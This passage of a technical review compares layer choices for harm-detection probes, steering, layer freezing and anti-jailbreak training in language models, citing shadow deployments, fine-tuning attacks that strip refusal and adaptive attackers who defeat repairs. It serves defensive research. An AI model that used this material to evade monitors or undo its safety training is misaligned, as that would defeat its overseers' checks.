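The experiment can't establish whether the drop occurs because upper layers override a warning from lower ones. In one of the jailbreak sets, the base prompt asks how to break into a car, and the variant puts a fake system message before the same question. The distance between the two prompts therefore measures the effect of the fake message rather than of harm. Hoffend also acknowledges that the study lacks harmless prompts in jailbreak formats, which could show the same drop.

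HERALD's results suggest the opposite, since its harm signal rose more steadily for jailbreaks than for any other category. The two studies used different measures and models of different sizes. HERALD fits a new direction at every layer, so it can follow a harm signal that changes form from layer to layer, whereas a distance between whole states also reflects everything else in the prompt. The disagreement gives designers a reason not to rely on a particular shape of curve or on the last few layers alone.

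### Probes in deployed systems

Developers of closed models have begun to describe their own probes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads every layer at once:

$$p_t = \sigma\big(w \cdot [x_t^{(1)};\ x_t^{(2)};\ \ldots;\ x_t^{(L)}] + b\big),$$

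where the brackets join the states of all $L$ layers at token $t$ into one long vector. The probe produces a score for each token as the model writes, and the system smooths the scores so that a single odd token doesn't cause an alarm.

The team tested the choice of layers on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past Claude Sonnet 4's safeguards. They set each probe to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe that read all layers, and every probe that read fewer layers did worse. Reading all layers also takes little compute. The team estimates that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

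Anthropic then ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting in December 2025, in a shadow deployment, which records decisions without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the two together would have refused 0.05%. A probe that flags 5% of traffic would be unusable if every flag blocked a reply, but it works well as a first filter. In more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight target questions.

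Google has also put probes into production versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gemini probe as a small network that takes weighted averages over windows of tokens and uses the highest one. This means a dangerous passage can trigger an alarm even in a long, otherwise harmless conversation.

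Alfano and colleagues built a probe for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI, to detect misuse in long sessions where the model writes and runs code. They labeled each request, action or explanation separately, so the probe can flag a harmful request and then stop flagging if the model refuses. Because the probe checks for harm in the reply as well as the request, it partly avoids the choice between detecting harm and detecting refusal.

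The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. It flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in a deliberately difficult test set and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Three text monitors flagged at most 0.09% of the coding sessions, though they judged whole sessions instead of checking every token. Running the probe on the same processors as the model reduced output by up to 8%, so counting operations can underestimate the probe's overhead.

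### Choosing layers for a new model

None of these studies supports using the same layer number or relative depth for every model. The following procedure uses their results to choose layers by testing.

1. Collect harmful and harmless requests with similar vocabulary for each category of harm that matters. Include harmless requests in jailbreak formats, harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Also set aside several thousand ordinary conversations. Even with no false alarms in 3,217 sessions, Alfano and colleagues could only conclude that the true rate was probably below 0.12%.

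2. Train a probe on every layer, at both the last token of the request and the last token of the template. Discard layers that do no better than a classifier that sees only the words. The requests that the model wrongly answers or refuses will show whether a probe follows harm or refusal.

3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and compare how many attacks of each type the layers catch at that rate. AUROC can be misleading here. On single requests about cyberattacks, the Beam probe had a higher AUROC than three text monitors, but all three did better when false alarms had to stay below 10%.

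4. Start with the best layer between about 0.3 and 0.6 of the depth. Lower layers tend to miss more harm, and higher ones seem to cope worse with fine-tuning. Then add layers that catch attacks the first one misses, and compare the result with a probe on all layers. Test both on types of attack that were absent from the training data, because a larger probe can more easily learn the quirks of familiar attacks.

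5. If customers will fine-tune the model, train a few copies on harmless data and a few on harmful data, and prefer layers whose scores change least. After each real fine-tune, run the same harmful and harmless test prompts again. If both groups' scores have moved but remain separate, reset the threshold. If they now overlap, train a new probe.

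## Which layers an intervention should change

A monitor can read any layer where harm is visible, because reading a layer doesn't affect the reply. An intervention meant to preserve or restore refusal, or to stop a model from refusing harmless requests, works only if the rest of the model responds to the change. Some interventions change the model's internal states while it runs, and others change its weights or protect them during further training. A layer that suits one kind may be a poor choice for the other.

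### Steering before the model commits

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports steering experiments on harmful Indian-language requests that Sarvam-30B had answered. The researchers added the harmfulness direction to the newest token's state at every generation step, and tried this at five of the model's 19 layers.

| Layer | Relative depth | Requests refused after steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
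| 5 | 0.26 | 87% |
| 8 | 0.42 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 80% |
| 12 | 0.63 | 47% |
| 14 | 0.74 | 29% |

Steering can affect only computation that happens after it. If components around layers 10 to 12 read the harm signal and start the refusal, steering at layer 8 can influence them, but steering at layer 14 comes after they have run. It still strengthens the signal in the residual stream, but few of the remaining components respond to it. Late steering can have some effect in a model that writes long replies, because it can change the next token, which the lower layers process in the following step. This may account for some of the 29% at layer 14.

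The percentages fit samples of about 15 requests per layer (13, 14, 12 and 7 out of 15 for the first four). Layers 5, 8 and 10 would then differ by only one or two requests, but the drop from layer 10 to layer 14 is too large to be chance. In what seems to have been a larger test at layer 10, the same push restored 65% of refusals instead of 80%. It also made the model refuse 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of harmful requests.

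Part of the decline could be because the push at layer 14 was weaker relative to the model's internal state. The researchers used the same strength setting at every layer, and internal states tend to grow longer in later layers. Repeating the sweep with a push of, say, a quarter of the state's length at each layer would separate this effect from the model's commitment to a decision.

### What late edits cost

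In the same study, the researchers also changed the last layer, where the model outputs the refusal word. They measured the damage to ordinary text by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. The unmodified model's perplexity on Wikipedia text is about 15.

| Change at layer 18 | Harmful requests refused | Perplexity relative to the unmodified model |
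| --- | --- | --- |
| Halving the attention output | 54% | 1.09 |
| Cutting the attention output to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Doubling the output of the feed-forward experts | 50% (of six requests) | 2.16 |
| Tripling the output of the shared expert | 0% | 23.7 |
| Editing or removing selected attention heads | 0–3% | 0.94–1.01 |

Halving the attention output was the only late edit that worked well. It raised perplexity from about 15 to about 16, and the model refused just one of 35 harmless requests. The attention part of layer 18 makes the refusal word less likely, so weakening it lets through a refusal signal that the model already produces. Strengthening that signal directly did much more damage. Tripling the strength of the shared expert (one that processes every token) raised perplexity to more than 300 and reduced the output to repeated markers. Cutting the attention output to a quarter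 restored fewer refusals than halving it and did more damage.

An edit at layer 18 can work even if the model commits around layers 11 and 12, because commitment concerns only information about harm. Even changing how the last layer turns its state into words can produce a refusal.

It is unclear whether early or late edits change refusals with less damage to the model's output, because the researchers didn't measure perplexity for steering and tested the edits on different sets of requests. How much late edits raise perplexity also varies between models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model run here without written reasoning, amplifying the late layers that produce refusals raised perplexity by only 20%. It raised the refusal rate by at most 24 percentage points, to 59%, and amplifying the layers more than threefold broke the model's output.

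### Why freezing the lower layers looked promising

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, but fine-tuning changes them, and a few dozen harmful training examples can remove refusal. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model but controls the training run can freeze some layers, keeping their weights fixed while the others change. The obvious candidates for freezing are the layers that produce refusal.

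The patching experiments by Lee and colleagues seemed to identify them. Write $F$ for the intact model's layers up to the transition depth and $G$ for those above it. Harmful training changes both, to $F'$ and $G'$. For a harmful request $x$, the results were

$$G(F(x)) \to \text{refusal}, \qquad G'(F'(x)) \to \text{answer}, \qquad G'(F(x)) \to \text{refusal}.$$

In the third result, the damaged upper layers still produce refusals when the intact model's state is patched into them, so the loss of refusal seems to depend on damage to the lower layers. Freezing the lower layers would guarantee that the upper layers always receive that intact state.

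Li, Yao and colleagues had already frozen their published safety layers with good results, but their further training used backdoored or ordinary instruction data. Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to the transition depth in six models and trained the remaining layers on 100 harmful examples. Before this training, the models refused 91% to 100% of the harmful test requests. The table shows the results afterwards, over three training runs per model.

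| Model | Total layers | Highest frozen layer | Refusals after training | Transition without freezing | Transition with freezing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 17 | 0–1% | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 32 | 15 | 0–3% | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 16 | 0–2% | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 20 | 0–1% | 19 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 31 | 0% | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 39 | 0–1% | 36–40 | 43 |

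Refusal disappeared in all six models. The argument for freezing is flawed because the patch tested $G'$, the upper layers produced when training could change every layer. Training with the lower layers frozen produces different upper layers, $G''$, and the patching result doesn't show that $G''(F(x))$ will be a refusal. Training can also change the unfrozen layers more strongly. When only the top four layers of Llama were trainable, training changed each of their weight matrices about 1.6 times as much as it did without freezing.

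The new transition has to lie above the frozen layers, because the damaged copy is identical to the intact model up to that point and a patch there changes nothing. Some upward shift is therefore automatic, and the distance is more informative. It was about ten layers in Llama, while in Tulu and OLMo-2-7B the transition usually settled just above the boundary. When Lee and colleagues froze only layers 0 to 5 of Llama, the transition stayed at layer 15, as expected if training uses those middle layers when they are free to change and other layers when they are frozen.

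Finding where a model computes refusal doesn't show where to protect it. Patching and swapping measure how information moves through one fixed set of weights, but protection depends on whether training can create another route, and any layer between the refusal signal and the output could provide one. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues reported a similar mismatch for factual knowledge. The layer where tracing located a fact was not the best layer to edit.

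Freezing other layers did little better. Freezing the published safety layers in the four models where they were identified left refusals at 0% to 19%, about the same as freezing equally many layers higher up. Freezing everything except the last layer preserved most refusals in the two OLMo models but at most 13% in the other four. With only the last layer trainable, a customer can also teach the model very little.

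### Where freezing does help

Lee and colleagues count a reply as a refusal only if it contains a standard phrase such as "I cannot", so they also had a separate model judge whether each reply was harmful. In OLMo-2-13B, freezing layers reduced the share of harmful replies from 89–95% to 23–63%. Llama improved least, from 94–98% to 89–92%. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of each model mostly had little effect, so the position of the frozen layers matters.

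Many of the newly harmless replies repeated the request and remarked that it was illegal or unethical. Across the six models, fluent replies that were safe but contained no standard refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. The frozen layers may therefore preserve some of the model's ability to recognize harm, while the retrained upper layers lose the tendency to refuse.

Freezing also works against small amounts of harmful data. After training on five harmful examples, Llama refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests with the freeze and at most 5% without it. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. At 25 examples, it still held in OLMo-2-7B, while Tulu and Qwen kept only part of their refusals.

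The most realistic test used 100 examples of an ordinary task with some harmful ones mixed in. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Harmful share of the training data | Refusals without freezing | Refusals with layers 0–17 frozen | Refusals with 18 other layers frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

The frozen model still learned the task, though slightly less well than the unfrozen one. Freezing is therefore a sensible precaution for a provider whose customers may upload a few harmful examples by accident, but it offers no real protection against a customer who chooses how many to include. The experiment kept the total at 100 examples, so it's also unclear whether the limit depends on the share of harmful examples or their number. A customer with 10,000 examples would reach 25 harmful ones at a share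 of 0.25%.

### Five checks for a defense based on location

Lee and colleagues also tested repairs that a provider can apply after the damage. The main one removes the two strongest components of the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix. They use the failures of both approaches to derive five checks for any defense that relies on locating a behavior.

1. Test the defense against an attacker who knows about it. Removing the two strongest components brought refusals back to 76–100% in four models, but an attacker who planned for this repair reduced them to zero in Llama.

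2. Report the range in which the defense works, including the point where it fails. For the Llama freeze, a test with only five harmful examples would have looked like a complete success.

3. Measure the effect on harmless requests. Adding the refusal direction back to a damaged Qwen model restored refusals of harmful requests to 98%, almost the original 99%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests.

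4. Compare the defense with a cruder change of the same size. One more elaborate repair held up against attackers who had prepared for the simpler repair, but shrinking the whole weight change by the same amount worked equally well.

5. Give the defender a way to notice failure. A detector that looked for unusual patterns in the weight changes flagged only 3 of the 14 cases in which the main repair had failed on Llama.

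The first check matters most when someone may be trying to remove refusal on purpose. The third and fourth checks matter more for a developer who only wants to reduce mistaken refusals, because nobody is trying to remove refusal during training.

### Training the middle layers to reduce over-refusal

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that a two-dimensional projection of Llama-2-7B's states visibly separates harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous at layer 13, but that the two groups overlap more and more in higher layers. Such a projection discards most of the information, so a probe might still separate the groups at layer 30. Still, the projection suggests that the distinction becomes less prominent after the middle of the model.

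Their method, GOAL, trains a model on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that sound dangerous. Refusals resemble one another, so the harmful examples all push the weights in similar directions, and this can drag the harmless-but-suspicious requests toward refusal as well. GOAL finds the ten main directions of that push, collects them in a matrix $V$, and removes them from the update $g$ that each harmless-but-suspicious example would make:

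$$\tilde{g} = g - VV^{\top}g.$$

A second part of the training pushes the two groups' states apart at the final layer. Only a block of about a third of the layers changes. To choose it, Chen and colleagues compare pairs of prompts by cosine similarity $\rho$ and compute a gap at each layer,

$$\text{gap}(l) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\rho_{\text{harmless, harmless}} + \rho_{\text{harmful, harmful}}\big) - \rho_{\text{harmless, harmful}},$$

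which is large when prompts resemble others of their own kind more than those of the other kind. They take the block over which the average growth of this gap is greatest. Because the growth from layer to layer adds up, this amounts to comparing the gap at the block's first and last layers. If the gap is 0.05 at layer 12 and 0.30 at layer 22, the block scores 0.25 divided by its ten steps, whatever happens in between.

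The rule selected layers 12 to 22 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, 13 to 26 in Llama-2-13B and 15 to 23 in Gemma-7B. In Llama-2-7B, only layers 12 to 14 overlap with the published safety layers, 6 to 14, although both methods start from cosine similarity between prompts. To test the choice, Chen and colleagues applied the same training to other blocks of Llama-2-7B. The first three columns give the share of harmless requests the model answered on three benchmarks, and the last gives the share of safe replies to harmful requests.

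| Layers trained | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest | CoCoNot | Safe replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26% | 80% | 72% | 96% |
| 1–11 | 62% | 83% | 80% | 96% |
| 12–22 | 77% | 95% | 90% | 96% |
| 23–32 | 56% | 81% | 75% | 97% |
| All 32 | 77% | 96% | 89% | 97% |

This is good evidence for changing the middle layers, because the three blocks are almost the same size and the middle one does best on every benchmark. Safety hardly differs between them, so the gain doesn't come from the model answering everything. However, training all the layers worked equally well, so the middle block's main advantage is having about a third as many weights to train. Training only the top ten layers still more than doubled the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts the model answered, so those layers evidently contribute to mistaken refusals too, or can at least learn to correct them.

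### Hardening a model at half its depth

Jailbreak prompts developed on one model often work on others. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to similarities between the models' internal states. Its defense trains a model so that its states on harmful prompts become less like those of a second, unchanged model. The training also pulls those states toward refusal and keeps the model's states and replies on harmless prompts close to what they were before training.

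AnchorRep compares the two models' states at one layer, halfway up, but changes small added matrices (adapters) in every layer. It depends on choosing that one layer well, whereas training looped models at randomly chosen depths avoided the choice. The table shows, for each comparison depth, the highest success rate among three sets of jailbreak prompts after training. The two models with 14 billion parameters have 40 layers, so their depths differ slightly from those listed.

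| Depth of the comparison | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen-1.5-14B | Phi-3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 9% | 2% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 37.5% | 6% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 44% | 3% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 47% | 22% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 53% | 5% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| 56% | 25% | 1% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 62.5% | 20% | 3% | 13% | 3% | 1% |

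Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that 50% depth is the best place to intervene, because it is the only depth that blocked the jailbreaks in all five models without damaging replies to harmless prompts. In Phi-3, for example, the jailbreak success rate was low at every depth, but between 5% and 48% of replies to harmless prompts were gibberish at every depth except 50%.

The results do not clearly support changing the middle layers. In Llama-3, the success rate was 3% at layer 14, 22% at layer 15 and 2% at layer 16. If refusal depended on a particular region, neighboring layers should give similar results. The jump at layer 15 looks more like variation between training runs, and each setting had only one run. In Qwen, depth made almost no difference.

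The sweep's design also favored half depth. The team chose its final settings after about 300 training runs, then moved the comparison to other layers without retuning. The results depend heavily on these settings. With the comparison at 47% of Mistral's depth, an earlier set turned 97% of replies to harmless prompts into gibberish. The final set produced no gibberish, but the model refused far more harmless requests. A fair sweep would spend the same effort on tuning at every depth.

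In Mistral, comparing states at several layers at once worked less well than comparing them at one layer, possibly because it spreads the training signal too thinly. In Llama-3, adapters in layers 12 to 19 did at least as well as adapters in all 32 layers when both sets had the same capacity. Prompts from the main jailbreak collection succeeded 0.3% of the time with the smaller set and 1.1% with the full set. In an earlier comparison, jailbreaks succeeded 31% to 44% of the time with adapters only in layers 12 to 20, and at most 2% with adapters in all layers, but the smaller set also had far fewer trainable weights.

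So the middle layers are enough for this defense, but other layers might work just as well. To test this, the team would have had to put the same capacity into eight low layers, then separately into eight high ones, which is the kind of control the fourth check requires. AnchorRep also only partly passes the first check. When attackers could work directly on the defended models, the most effective of five methods still succeeded 42% to 88% of the time, down from 68% to 94% without the defense.

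### Scoring layers automatically

Developers of models that accept images and video often lack harmful images to test with, so they can't easily try every layer. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) instead choose a layer for steering mainly from text. They compute a refusal direction from text prompts at every layer and add it at a single layer when an image or video seems harmful.

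Choosing the layer where steering produces the most refusals would be a mistake. At layer 10 of Gemma3, steering caused the model to refuse 96.4% of safe images. The team's method, MARS, therefore scores each layer on three things:

$$S(l) = S_{\text{consistency}}(l) + S_{\text{separation}}(l) + S_{\text{margin}}(l).$$

MARS gives each layer three scores and picks the layer with the highest total. The first score is the cosine between refusal directions from two different sets of prompts, which is low if the direction depends on the particular prompts. The second is how accurately the layer sorts new prompts into harmful and harmless ones by the nearest group average. The third is how far harmless prompts lie on the harmless side of the midpoint between the groups. MARS rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 across the layers before adding them up.

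| Model | Chosen layer | Unsafe images refused before | Unsafe images refused after | Safe images refused after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma3 4B | 26 | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 22 | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 25 | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 23 | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22 | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% |

The chosen layers differ from those where simple steering produced the most refusals of unsafe images, which were layer 31 in Gemma3, 16 in Qwen3-VL and 19 in InternVL. Steering every layer instead of one reduced refusals of unsafe images to below 1% in Gemma3 and Molmo2, and lowered InternVL's accuracy on a general test of image understanding from 36.5% to 18.0%. Even at the chosen layer, Qwen3.5 lost about 11 percentage points on that test, so a low refusal rate on safe images doesn't guarantee that a model stays useful.

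An intervention at a good layer can still fail if its direction captures something besides harm. In these models, the presence of an image itself moves the state toward refusal. D'Incà and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average state for randomly colored images. Without that correction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images.

How much the three parts of the score mattered depended on the model. Without the separation score, MARS picked a different layer in Molmo2 and refusals of unsafe images dropped from 68.1% to 12.3%, whereas removing any one part left the results unchanged in both Qwen models. D'Incà and colleagues compared their choice with steering all layers, but not with a simple rule such as always using the layer two thirds of the way up. Until someone makes that comparison, a developer could test the few highest-scoring layers and one fixed middle layer on a small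 set of safe and unsafe images, then keep whichever restores the most refusals without degrading ordinary use too much.
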